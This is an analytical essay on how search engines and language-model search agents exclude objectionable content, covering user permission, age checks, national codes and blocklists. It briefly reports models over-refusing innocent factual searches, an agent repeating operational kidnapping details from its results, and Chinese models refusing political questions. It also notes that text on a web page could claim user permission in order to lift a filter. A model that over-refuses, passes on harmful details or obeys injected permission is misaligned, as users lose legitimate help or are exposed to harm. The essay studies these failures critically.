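Slate's *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms* describes a test of Google's and Bing's suggestions for 110 words related to sex. Bing offered none for "homosexual". A Microsoft spokesperson explained that seemingly benign queries can sometimes lead to adult content. Bing withheld suggestions because of what a search for the word might find, so even someone looking for a support group got none. Bing also treated some words as spelling mistakes. For example, "fingering" led to recipes for fingerling potatoes, which would not help a violin student looking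 for fingering charts.

That test is more than ten years old and covered suggestions rather than search results, but filters can also block language models on innocent searches. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave search agents 211 factual questions about subjects such as films, sport and medicine. Usage-policy filtering stopped GPT-5.4 on 37 of them.

With propaganda, an agent is most likely to go wrong by mistaking a question about an outlet for a request for its content. Someone who asks who owns RT has named the outlet without asking to read it. An agent that treats every mention of RT as a request for its content would fill what should be a neutral answer with RT's own account of itself.

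### When the agent writes the query

With a language-model search agent, the search engine receives the agent's words instead of the user's. The picture researcher might ask for "wartime posters, including propaganda", and the agent might search for "wartime poster design", which leaves out the propaganda. It might take a request for "nude photography" as a request for erotic pictures. Or it might read a page that mentions a magazine of the period and search for "vintage erotica", which the user never asked for.

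*Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which analyses more than 14 million search requests, classifies the changes between an agent's successive queries as making the query more specific, making it more general, exploring something different, or repeating it. In sessions that called for reasoning, exploration made up nearly 48 per cent of the changes. Exploration is useful for research, but it is also when an agent is most likely to stray from the user's request. When an agent makes a query more general, it may drop the word that showed the user wanted objectionable content.

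Vague requests seem to make this worse. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three deep research agents, which run many searches to produce a long answer, and measured how much the last query differed in meaning from the first. Only the vaguest version of a request significantly increased this drift in all three agents. Removing the user's preferences didn't significantly change it in any of them. The measure doesn't show whether the agents moved away from what the user wanted, since the first query may have been the worse one. But an agent that starts from a vague request is evidently a poor judge of what the user has allowed it to look for in later queries.

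The wording of a search query also doesn't reliably show what the user requested. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, a user asks an agent for help with a kidnapping. The agent searches for kidnapping cases, perhaps to explain the law, and then repeats operational details from the results. On two of their three sets of harmful requests, harmful answers were rarest when the agent didn't search and most common when at least one of its queries was unsafe. This correlation may not be causal, because the worst requests may well produce both the unsafe queries and the harmful answers.

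### How far permission carries

An agent can avoid many of these problems by storing the user's permission separately from its queries. It would record which class of content the user asked for, which task the permission covers and when it expires, then check that record before each search. If the user had asked for propaganda, that exclusion would stay lifted even when a query left out the word "propaganda". Adding "erotic" to a query wouldn't lift the exclusion on erotic content, because the agent can't grant itself permission.

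When a user permits objectionable content for one part of a task, that permission should cover only the sub-queries that serve that part. The picture researcher's request for propaganda posters shouldn't loosen the filter on the search for photographs. Brave's per-search setting would let an agent filter the two searches differently for adult material, but an account-wide setting applies to both.

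In a conversation, permission should last as long as the task. "More from 1943" continues the poster research, so the user doesn't need to ask again. But someone who has been looking at pornography and then wants pictures of cheerleaders for a school newsletter has started a new task. The penalties used above are 4 for wrongly continuing and 0.2 for making the user ask again, so the agent should carry permission into a new task only if it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the user still wants the material, which it seldom will be.

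Users must also be able to withdraw permission, and agents don't handle changes of mind very well. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that agents did worse when users revised their requests than when they received a clean version. Conversations with the same number of turns but no revisions caused much less trouble, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The agents often did leave out a goal that the user had deleted. When they had to call software functions, a common mistake was putting a replacement value in the wrong slot. The benchmark didn't test content filters, but an agent with this weakness might respond to "no explicit pictures, please" by filtering the posters but not the photographs.

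Scheduled searches need more care, because the user isn't there when they run. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) simulates agents that follow up later with users whose intentions have shifted, mostly by adding requirements to the same basic request. A weekly search might gain a new requirement because a colleague now reads the results too. The permission to include objectionable content should therefore appear beside the scheduled task, where the user can remove it, and should end when the schedule does. An agent should also keep explicit pictures out of its notifications, which may appear on a screen during a meeting.

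When one agent delegates part of a search to another, it should pass on permission only for the class of content and the subtask concerned. The second agent can narrow that permission but not widen it, and it must still follow its own operator's exclusions. It also needs a way to trace the permission to the user. Otherwise, anyone could lift the filter by writing on a web page that the user wants explicit results.

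### Asking instead of guessing

An agent that is unsure could simply ask. In the study by Tao and colleagues, each question contained one to three deliberate ambiguities, and a language model played the user and supplied a clue if the agent asked for one. The researchers compared how often nine models got past an ambiguous step, depending on what they did there:

| What the agent did | Average success rate |
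|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

More searching didn't help, probably because only the user knew the missing fact. The first figure somewhat overstates how much asking helps, since the simulated user always had the right clue ready, while real users can be vague or impatient. The agents also chose when to ask, so they may have guessed on the harder steps.

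Deciding when to ask a question seems harder for models than asking a good one. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but nearly 95 per cent of those questions were accurate. When told to watch for ambiguity, the models raised their average score for detecting it from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100, but their share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6 to 33.7 per cent.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, found a similar reluctance in older models. They wrote 210 questions that fitted both an obscure correct answer and a well-known wrong one, and let 17 models search and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 did best, with 13.73 per cent correct, although it reached 67.88 per cent when given the missing details from the start. In a further test, forcing it to ask eight questions raised its accuracy from 20 to 40 per cent. Asking often wasn't enough by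 itself, though, since GPT-4o-mini asked questions in about 74 per cent of its turns and still answered only 7 per cent of the test correctly.

Deng and colleagues also note that commercial research agents ask for clarification once, before they begin to search. An agent that excludes objectionable content by default often needs to ask later. The picture researcher's agent, for example, may discover only after several searches that some of the important photographs were sold as pornography.

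Neither benchmark covers requests for objectionable material, and both score answers as right or wrong. An agent that excludes such material by default can simply leave it out and say so instead of asking. In the example of the ambiguous word, if the agent asked all 1,000 people and each answer took one tap, the total burden would be 200, compared with 150 for hiding the results silently and 30 for hiding them behind a visible option. Most of those people would have given the agent no reason to ask them about pornography.

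For a long task, asking the user can be better than giving a notice. If users learn what is missing only at the end, and must repeat an hour's work to get it, with the inconvenience counted as 2 each, the notice causes a total inconvenience of 300, more than the question does. An agent should then ask as soon as it finds that the exclusion affects the result, and carry on with the rest while it waits.

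### The embarrassment of asking

All these calculations rest on the assumption that a request is one tap and takes the same effort for everybody. For some people, effort is the smallest obstacle. They may share a screen, use a voice assistant in the kitchen, or work for an operator that can read the agent's search queries. Someone who wants frank pictures because of a medical worry may not want to ask a machine for "explicit material" at all. Deng and colleagues mention privacy and fatigue among the concerns that questioning raises, but they didn't measure either.

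If 50 of the 150 people in the example would rather go without than ask, the total burden of the visible option rises from 30 to 70. That is still the lowest of any policy for an ambiguous word, but most of it falls on those 50 people, and the provider receives no complaints from them. Wording can reduce the problem. An adult can answer "Some results are hidden. Show them?" without being accused of looking for pornography or having to give a reason. A private setting is better still for people who control their own accounts, because they need to ask only once and can do it when nobody is watching.

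## When asking is not enough: checking the user's age

A fourteen-year-old can ask for pornography as clearly as an adult can. Under Nagenborg's rule both get the same answer, because the agent considers only whether someone has told it to include the material. An age condition adds a second test:

The agent shows a page from an excluded class only if the user has explicitly requested that class and the agent has good grounds to think the user is an adult.

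Stronger rules apply as before. A request is still necessary, but it no longer unlocks anything by itself.

The earlier calculation of when to hide a page shows why. When an adult asks for pornography, the harm of showing it to them falls to zero, but when a child asks, it doesn't. Let *r* be the probability that the person asking is under 18, K the harm of showing pornography to a child, and W the cost to an adult of not getting what they asked for. Showing the page has an expected cost of *r*K and withholding it costs (1 − *r*)W, so the agent should show it only if

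*r* < W / (W + K)

If K is 20 and W is 1, *r* must be below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, for the agent to comply. If a tenth of the people who made such requests were minors, an agent that knew nothing else about them would have to refuse every request. An age check gives the agent a separate value of *r* for each person, ideally close to 0 or 1.

### Australia's search code

Australia has enforceable rules that set an age condition for search engines. Industry associations drafted the *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), and eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, registered it in June 2025. Its requirements depend on whether the user is signed in to an account and on the search engine's estimate of their age.

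People who search without signing in don't need an age check. The search engine must blur images of pornography and of high-impact violence by default, but it can leave the links and text unchanged.

Accounts differ on whether a signed-out user can remove the blur. Digital Rights Watch's *The 'Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code' Explainer* (2026) says users must prove they are over 18 before turning off safe search. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), a fact sheet, also describes the images as blurred until the user logs in and confirms their age. But the code itself requires only "default blurring" and doesn't require search engines to prevent users from turning it off. When the age checks began, Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that signed-out users could still easily disable Google SafeSearch.

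The search engine must assess the age of signed-in users where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. If it judges that someone is probably under 18, it must apply its highest safety setting by default and filter out any pornography and high-impact violence it detects. The code doesn't explicitly bar these users from changing the setting, but a filter that a child could switch off would hardly serve the stated purpose of preventing access.

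The code does not require search engines to exclude material by default for signed-in adults. They must let these users choose blurring or filtering. This reverses Nagenborg's rule, because the material stays in unless the user asks to have it left out. For all users, however, search engines must design their ranking to make pornography less likely to appear for "search queries not intended to solicit the material".

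The code's definition of search results includes longer answers and summaries, "whether generated by artificial intelligence or otherwise", so it covers an AI-written summary on a search page but not a standalone AI tool answering the same question. Such tools generally come under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), which has separate provisions for generative services that also give access to pornography they did not generate.

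The search code covers written answers less well than pictures. eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) defines online pornography mostly in terms of images and depictions. Material that describes sexual activity "in a high impact manner" falls into a separate category, which the search code's filtering duties don't mention. A search engine might therefore meet the minimum requirement by filtering pictures while its AI summary describes the same scenes in words.

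If a website breaks its own code, for example by failing to check visitors' ages, and doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of a notice, eSafety can order search engines to stop linking to the page. Even an adult who searches for the page by name will then not find it. The Administrative Review Tribunal can review the order.

### Dates, fines and the law that replaces the code

The code came into force on 27 December 2025 and gave search engines another six months to introduce age checks for signed-in users. Information Age reported that this requirement took effect on 27 June 2026. Many people with old Google or Microsoft accounts would not notice, because the companies probably already knew they were adults. *Googling without ID is not banned under new regulations* (Atkinson, 2026) found claims that Australians had to upload identification for every search to be false.

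The maximum penalty is A$54.6 million per breach, according to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*. The fact sheet of April 2026 and most news reports, which are less recent, give A$49.5 million. The two figures probably reflect the same maximum, since Australian law sets such fines in penalty units, whose dollar value rises over time. A child who gets past a filter faces no penalty, and one explicit picture in a child's results does not by itself put the search engine in breach.

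The code may not last long in this form. On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a digital duty of care law that takes effect in a year. *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) reports that the law replaces the existing codes and standards with a single duty to protect users from serious harm. The maximum fine rises to 5 per cent of a company's global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater. For search, the main effect is that a general duty replaces the code's specific instructions on which users get blurred results and which get filtered results. *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (Daily Maverick, 2026) reports that some industry groups expect platforms to remove too much to avoid punishment.

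### Britain and the United States

Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services* (2025) is the British counterpart. It came into force on 25 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services entered into force*. Its measures are recommendations, but a company that follows them counts as having met its legal duties. A company that uses another method must record how that method meets those duties.

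Ofcom makes protection the default for all UK users unless the search service has reasonable grounds to think they are adults. A user's own statement of their age is not enough. UK child protection law puts pornography in its most serious category of lawful content, along with material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The service should blur images in this category and rank other results in it lower.

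| User | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Signed out, or age unknown | Blur explicit and very violent images by default | Blur pornographic images and rank other pornographic results lower |
| Signed in and judged to be an adult | No default exclusion; offer blurring and filtering | No blurring or demotion required |
| Signed in and judged to be under 18 | Filter out pornography and high-impact violence | Large general search services filter out pornography, and the user can't switch the filter off |

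The British code doesn't require search engines to introduce new age checks. A large search engine must filter results for users it has identified as children by "any existing means", whereas in Australia it must assess the age of its account holders.

Ofcom also doesn't require a service to rank a harmful result lower if the request is so specific that this result is reasonably the most relevant one. Services may also let users change the default settings. Someone of unknown age can therefore still find a pornographic site by typing its name, and only users whom the service has identified as children lose that option altogether.

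In the leading US case on pornography sites, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court voted six to three in June 2025 to uphold a Texas age-verification law. The law required commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that adults have no constitutional right to avoid age verification, so the law burdened their speech only incidentally. The Court therefore asked whether the law advanced an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Texas should have had to meet the stricter test that normally applies to laws that limit speech because of its content.

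A general search engine falls far below the one-third threshold, and the Texas law doesn't hold search engines liable just for linking to a site. The decision lets states require pornography sites to check users' ages, but leaves open whether states could require the same of a service that people also use to find bus timetables and medical advice. eSafety's *Submission to inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025) counted 20 American states with age laws for adult content.

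### How a service works out someone's age

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The Australian codes list several acceptable methods, and each can fail in a different way.

| Method | What it relies on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Photo identification | A document matched to the person | Someone borrows a document, or an adult has none |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie that software analyses | The estimate is a few years out |
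| Credit card check | Possession of a card | A teenager uses a parent's card, or an adult has none |
| Digital identity wallet | Proof of age stored on a phone | Another person uses the phone |
| Parent's confirmation | The parent's word | The parent gives the wrong age |
| Inference from data | Account history and behaviour | Several people share the account |

A service can also accept a signal from another company that has already checked the user's age. It can't rely on a button that says "I am over 18" or on terms of use that bar children.

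Parents are not always a reliable safeguard. Most social media platforms set a minimum age of 13, but eSafety found that 36 per cent of children aged 8 to 12 who had used social media had their own account. Of the children with their own account, 77 per cent had help setting it up, mostly from parents or carers.

Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT University, told Information Age that facial age estimates are typically wrong by one to three years. A 16-year-old may therefore pass as 18, and a 19-year-old may be turned away. A service could require an estimated age of at least 21. If estimates were never wrong by more than three years, no 17-year-old would pass, but some 23-year-olds would be estimated at 20 and have to prove their age another way. A higher threshold lets through fewer children but turns away more adults, so a single accuracy figure gives little information about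 how a system treats either group.

### The 12 per cent figure and ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's age prediction system estimates from account signals and behaviour whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had at one stage classed minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. That is a share of minors, not of all users, so at that rate the system would treat about 120,000 of every million minors as adults. The figure doesn't show how many adults the system treats as minors, and the rate may have changed since.

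Whether such a system is good enough depends on both errors. Suppose a million people ask for pornography, a tenth of them are minors, and the system also mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors (an invented rate).

| | Treated as adults | Treated as minors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 12,000 | 88,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 855,000 | 45,000 | 900,000 |
| All users | 867,000 | 133,000 | 1,000,000 |

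Minors make up 1.4 per cent of the people the system treats as adults. That is below the 4.8 per cent threshold, so with these penalties the agent should act on the estimate. The total penalty is 285,000, compared with 900,000 for refusing everyone and 2 million for refusing nobody. But the system still treats 12,000 minors as adults, and about a third of the people it restricts are adults. Someone who thought showing pornography to a child was 100 times as bad as refusing an adult would set the threshold at about 1 per cent and reject the system.

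In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that users verified as adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from that December. The company postponed this "adult mode" and in March 2026 put it on hold indefinitely. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Both mainly concern what the model writes, whereas a search agent mostly passes on what other people have published. But an assistant that searches and writes in the same conversation could well use one age estimate for both, and a wrong estimate would then affect its search results too.

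### Signing out

Given points out that young people can get round Australia's age checks by signing out, because they can still reach the content by clicking on the links. They don't need a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location.

eSafety has two replies. The first is that the codes work together, so a child who clicks through to a pornography site should meet an age check there. This depends on the site. Large commercial ones have reason to comply, but a search engine also finds obscure foreign sites that may not, and eSafety can only have those delisted one at a time.

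The other reply is that the codes mainly aim to prevent accidental exposure. eSafety surveyed people aged 16 to 18 and found that, of those who had seen online pornography, 30 per cent first came across it unintentionally before they were 13. Two in five first saw it when it appeared while they were searching for something else, visiting a gaming site or checking social media. The survey doesn't separate the three, so we can't tell from it how much of this exposure search engines cause. Still, blurring pictures is a sensible way to protect a ten-year-old who types an innocent word.

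The Australian code does little to stop a fifteen-year-old who types an explicit query. For signed-out users, it in effect keeps Nagenborg's original rule, under which a clear enough request is sufficient whoever makes it. The age condition applies only to people who choose to sign in, which gives a teenager who wants pornography a good reason not to.

A language-model search agent could widen or narrow this gap. If it runs searches from its provider's servers, the search engine may treat every user as signed out. But the agent could also pass on a signal that its user is over 18, which the Australian codes allow a service to rely on if the original check was adequate. The signal needn't include a name or a date of birth. When one agent hands a search to another, it should pass on both this signal and the user's permission, because both are needed.

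### Privacy and adults who are turned away

Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, objects that nobody has shown that age checks for search are necessary or effective. It adds that a person can replace a stolen password but not a face. In eSafety's survey of young people, 63 per cent were also concerned about privacy and security. While 59 per cent wanted age checks on pornography services, only 33 per cent wanted them on search engines.

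eSafety answers that the codes don't require identity documents, that companies must obey privacy law, and that no one has to send it any information about what individuals search for. Its guidance tells companies to offer more than one method and not to rely on government identification alone. Google, for example, accepts an identity document, a selfie or a credit card, and says that its contractor deletes the selfie after estimating the person's age.

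These protections limit misuse of the age check, but they do less to protect the searches tied to the account, which may go back years. An adult who would rather not ask a machine for explicit material now has to ask while signed in, perhaps after showing a passport. Adults can protect their privacy by searching signed out, but the same option lets teenagers avoid the age check. A rule that closed this gap would have to check the age of everyone who searched.

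eSafety also says that adults keep their right to lawful material. In search this is mostly true, because an adult whom the system misjudges can sign out and click on a blurred picture. It helps less with a service that requires an account. There, a 19-year-old whose face looks too young needs a second method, and one with no credit card or identity document may have none that works. Ofcom's code recommends that services handle appeals against age assessments, and this should help those who are willing to make one.

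### Teenagers and sexual-health information

The Australian code requires the highest safety setting for signed-in teenagers. In the 2002 *JAMA* study, filters at their strictest setting blocked far more health pages than at the intermediate setting, but hardly any more pornography. Filters have surely improved since then, but a law that requires a product's strictest setting lets the company decide how strict that is, and a company that risks a fine for showing too much has little reason to loosen it.

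The code does not class health information as pornography, so filtering out a page about contraception for a 15-year-old is a mistake. Digital Rights Watch expects filters to wrongly hide many pages, including medical and cultural ones. It gives the example of Courbet's painting *L'Origine du monde*, which it says Google's and Bing's image searches do not return.

eSafety replies that search engines must improve how well their safety tools assess context, which should reduce the wrongful filtering of health information. The code does contain this duty, and it also requires staff who can consider context when they review reported material. But it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't ask companies to publish one.

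The code also makes it easier to report pornography that the filter missed than pages it wrongly blocked. A search engine must provide a tool for reporting missed pornography, review each report and tell the user the outcome. For other problems with access to restricted material, it need only accept feedback, which it "should consider". Ofcom's code does somewhat better because it tells large services to decide appeals about content and monitor how accurate those decisions are, though teenagers can't complain about a missing page if they don't know it exists.

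## Who decides what counts as objectionable

In Australia, industry associations and a regulator were left to distinguish pornography from advice on contraception. Elsewhere, a state panel, the company that trained the model, the school that deploys it, or the student might make that decision.

### The state

Google was already excluding sites from its German results before the 2005 agreement that Nagenborg cites. In October 2002, Zittrain and Edelman reported in *Localized Google search result exclusions* that 113 sites were missing, in whole or in part, from Google's French or German versions. They had compared how many pages the French, German and American versions returned from each of several thousand sites known or likely to be controversial. Of the 113 sites, 65 were missing from both European versions and the other 48 only from the French one.

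Many of the missing sites promoted white supremacy or denied the Holocaust, which French and German laws restrict. Others were harder to explain, including several fundamentalist Christian and anti-abortion sites mentioned in The Harvard Crimson's *Google Found Censoring Extremist Websites* (2002). Some sites may have been missing because their domain names were banned under a previous owner. The total can't be estimated from the count of 113, because the researchers checked only sites they expected to be missing.

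Google's German version left out the top three American results for Stormfront, an American white supremacist forum, and moved the rest up without telling the user. In *Google Filters Sites in France and Germany*, the company said that it removed sites that might conflict with local laws and that "we only react to requests that come to us". It would not say how many sites it had removed. Search Engine Watch's *Revisiting Google Censorship In Germany & France* describes five spot checks of Yahoo's German and French versions that found little or no sign of the same filtering. Either Google was removing more than it needed to, or governments had not sent Yahoo the same requests.

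French and German users could still find the missing sites on google.com. This was close to Nagenborg's exception, but users had to know that sites were missing before they would think to look there.

The 2005 agreement made the practice formal. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring Body for Search Engine Providers* (Palzer, 2005) lists the founding members as Google, Lycos, MSN Deutschland, Yahoo, T-Online and T-Info. They worked with a federal review board for media harmful to minors on a procedure to keep certain addresses out of their results. At the time, nobody seemed to have decided what message, if any, a user would see after searching for one of those addresses.

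The board's list is more carefully made than the 2002 findings might suggest. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Zugang zu den nicht öffentlichen Teilen der Liste jugendgefährdender Medien* (2021), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out how it worked in April 2021. A panel of twelve normally decided. The federal family ministry appointed the chair, associations and social groups named eight members, and the state governments named three. A panel of three could deal with obvious cases. The board could add a website only if the states' central supervisory body for youth media protection applied for it. The list had four parts:

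| Part | Mostly contains | Who may have the material | Can the public read the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Books, films, games | Adults | Yes |
| B | The same, where the board thinks the content is criminal | Nobody may distribute it | Yes |
| C | Websites | Adults, in a closed group with age checks | No |
| D | Websites whose content the board thinks is criminal | Nobody may distribute it | No |

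If a court found that material in part B or D was not criminal after all, the board had to move it to one of the milder parts.

This is about the best case for letting the state decide, because the criteria are in a statute, the panel includes people from outside government, and a judge can overrule the panel on what is criminal. A search company that decides for itself which complaints to act on, as Google did in 2002, offers none of these safeguards.

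But the search engines agreed to drop every web address on the list, in part C as well as part D. The voluntary agreement therefore goes further than the law, which allows a site in part C to serve adults behind an age check. Adults can't find such a site through a search engine that follows the agreement, even if they explicitly ask for it.

The web parts of the list are also secret, because the legislature feared that people would use them to find the listed sites. In 2013 a court in Cologne rejected a freedom-of-information request for them. It held that the applicant's purpose was irrelevant, since information once released could reach children. Some members of parliament later asked to see the secret parts to avoid linking to listed sites from their own websites. The research service concluded that the law gave them no right to see those parts. The board offered to check individual links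 for them instead.

Secrecy makes it hard to find mistakes in the list and hard for outsiders to check whether companies comply. *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that a published copy of the list contained many dead sites and cases of over-blocking. Henrich (2020), in *Youth protection body publishes report on search engine filter mechanisms*, describes a test of Google and Bing that the German media regulators commissioned. Bing was still showing addresses from the list, and removed them when notified. With their safety settings on, both engines filtered pornography well but showed results about violence, self-harm and extremism unchanged. Fifteen years after the agreement, the companies applied their own category much better than the state's.

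Other countries' lists also include sites outside their stated purpose. *Topics of Controversy* (Weinberg, Sharif and colleagues, 2017) analysed 15 lists said to be real blocklists, from 12 countries including Germany. Eight consisted overwhelmingly of pornography, but all eight included some other sites, even though six of them came from countries whose official policy was to block only pornography.

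The lists also had little in common. Weinberg and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of addresses on both lists by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

On a scale where identical lists score 1, the Danish and Norwegian lists scored 0.12, so only about one in eight of the addresses on either list was on both. This may not reflect a disagreement about pornography, because the lists were a year apart and two censors who agreed on everything would still find different parts of a very large web. But whether a page is listed evidently depends a good deal on who happened to notice it.

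In China, the state has fewer limits on what it can list. *Missing Links*, a 2023 report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, compared search censorship on eight platforms operating there and found more than 60,000 rules that removed some or all results for particular queries. Under some of the milder rules, a search returned only pages from approved sources such as state media, so a person who searched for a banned subject could see a full page of results and have no reason to suspect a filter. Microsoft's Bing was one of the eight, and its political rules affected more results than those of Baidu, China's largest search engine.

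Chinese language models behave similarly. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused considerably more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. A search agent built on such a model could leave out a subject even if it uses an uncensored search engine.

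Germany's list and China's rules differ in what they cover and who can challenge them. A user can hardly tell from the results which kind of list was used. The EU's sanctions on Russian outlets at least name the outlets, so a historian can find out what is missing and why.

### The provider and the operator

Companies make most decisions about lawful material. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026.

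Both documents rank the parties who may instruct a model. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic gives the most trust to itself, then to operators, then to users, though it says this is not a strict hierarchy. An operator can expand or restrict what users may change, but only within the limits Anthropic sets.

Suppose that an agent leaves out several classes of material by default. Let P be the classes that the provider allows it to show on request, O the classes that the operator allows, and U the classes that the user has asked for. The agent can then show

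P ∩ O ∩ U

which is whatever appears in all three sets. If a provider allows propaganda and nude photography, a school allows only propaganda, and a student asks for both, the student gets the posters. At a picture archive that allows both, the picture researcher gets everything. Nagenborg's "unless explicitly being told" covers only U, so his exception has effect only in the space that two companies have left open.

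Users can have little say over how a model handles sexual material. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec told the model not to write erotica, apart from contexts such as science, history, news and art, and an ordinary user could not lift the restriction by asking. The rule covers what the model writes, including a search agent's answer, but not what it finds. A model with this rule may therefore be reluctant to describe what a pornographic page contains, even to an adult who has asked. Anthropic's constitution contains one absolute ban in this area, on generating child sexual abuse material, and leaves most other cases to the model's judgement, the operator's settings and the company's separate usage policies.

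Both companies aim for balance on politics and do not treat political material as a category to leave out. Under the Model Spec, the model should take an objective point of view by default but still help users who want an argument for one side. Anthropic wants Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum and to keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself unless an operator changes that default. Neither policy gives a model any reason to withhold a wartime poster from the picture researcher.

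There are sensible reasons to let providers decide. They see how people misuse their products, they can correct a rule within days, and they carry much of the blame when something goes wrong. Both companies also publish their rules, while Germany does not publish its list of websites. Under the constitution, whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

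But a provider has its own interests. An embarrassing result can hurt it far more than a missing page, so it has a reason to set the harm of showing something (S in the earlier calculation) higher than its users would. It also sets one policy for hundreds of millions of people, who have no vote and often only a few rival products to switch to. Its published rules describe what it intends, but models don't always follow written policies, as the tests by Song and colleagues showed, and a separate classifier may block an answer that the rules allow.

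### Independent labellers

In the 1990s a group of engineers designed PICS, the Platform for Internet Content Selection, to avoid having any single authority decide what counts as objectionable. Paul Resnick and James Miller described it in *PICS: Internet Access Controls Without Censorship* (1996). PICS separated describing a page from deciding whether to block it.

A labelling service first publishes its rating scales, for example one for nudity from 0 to 4 and another for violence. The service or the page's publisher then labels the page in a standard format that any software can read. The label can be sent with the page, or the reader's software can fetch it from a separate server without involving the publisher. The software then compares the label with the limits that a parent, a school or the reader has set.

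A medical page might be labelled 3 for nudity and 0 for violence. One family might hide everything above 1 on either scale, and another might ignore nudity and hide only violence. The families don't have to agree with each other or with the labeller about what is objectionable. A church, a teachers' union and a museum association could each label the same page, and readers could choose which of them to trust.

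PICS fits default exclusion well, because an explicit request would change the reader's limit without changing the label. It could also make propaganda easier to handle, because people who disagree about whether a page is propaganda may still agree on a descriptive label such as "published by a foreign ministry".

The system depended on labels that hardly anyone supplied. Few readers filtered by label, so publishers had little reason to label their pages, and the shortage of labels gave readers little reason to filter. Hiding every unlabelled page would have hidden most of the web, while showing them all would have left the filter with little effect. Major browsers supported the system for years, but in 2009 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, replaced it with a newer format that did not become popular either.

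Language models might solve the shortage of labels, since a model can describe a page in seconds whether or not its publisher cooperates. But whoever trained the model then becomes the labeller for everyone, which largely removes the choice among labellers that PICS was meant to provide.

Civil liberties groups worried instead that PICS might succeed. The American Civil Liberties Union warned in *Fahrenheit 451.2* (1997) that governments could make voluntary labels compulsory and then block pages by label. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that the system's neutrality made it more dangerous, because anyone between the reader and the page, such as an internet provider or a government, could filter with the same labels a parent used, without the reader knowing.

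It is a good objection, and the history since then partly supports it. States have built extensive filters without PICS, so censorship evidently didn't require labels, but labels would have made it easier. An AI system that describes every page for its users' benefit would too. Designers can reduce the danger by applying the limits on the reader's own device and showing the reader what they are, but they can't stop a legislature from ordering something else.

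### The public

Companies that write the rules could at least ask people what the rules should be. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise it called collective alignment. It recruited just over 1,000 people from various countries, showed them prompts on which their values were likely to differ, and asked them to rank several answers and explain their choices. OpenAI then compared the rankings with what its Model Spec implied.

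The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI turned their views into proposed changes and adopted some. It did not adopt two that bear directly on default exclusion. Participants were more willing than the Model Spec to allow erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI said it shared the aim but needed to do more work before it could offer this safely. They were also more willing to allow political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass political targeting.

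Both decisions are defensible. A survey participant judging a single answer has no particular reason to think about what happens when someone requests a million of them. But the exercise was advisory. On sexual content and political persuasion, the two subjects Nagenborg picked as examples, the public leaned towards allowing more, and the company made the final decision.

A random sample of 1,000 people would estimate a worldwide share to within about 3 percentage points, but it would be much less precise for individual countries. Spread evenly over 20 countries, it would include 50 people from each, with a margin of error of about 14 points per country. If 55 per cent of the Kenyans in such a sample objected to a picture, it would still be possible that a clear majority of all Kenyans objected to it or that a clear majority did not. The people who sign up for paid surveys about AI also aren't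 a random sample.

A larger survey would reduce the first problem but not the one that matters most to minorities. Suppose 70 per cent of people in a country would rather not see pictures of breastfeeding in their search results. That is a decent reason to blur the pictures by default, but no reason to keep them from a new mother who asks. Surveys are best at measuring what most people expect, and a default only has to suit most people as long as the others can change it.

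### The user

Nagenborg's second type of agent learns its norms from its user, so the person whose search results are filtered decides what counts as objectionable. Users can now also write the rules down.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2025) asked 37 non-programmers to build their own moderation filters by labelling examples, writing rules, or describing to a language model what they wanted to remove. The plain-language descriptions produced the best filters, but participants preferred different methods in different situations. With every method, they had trouble improving a filter after the first attempt. Some pasted examples into their descriptions or wrote descriptions that looked like rules.

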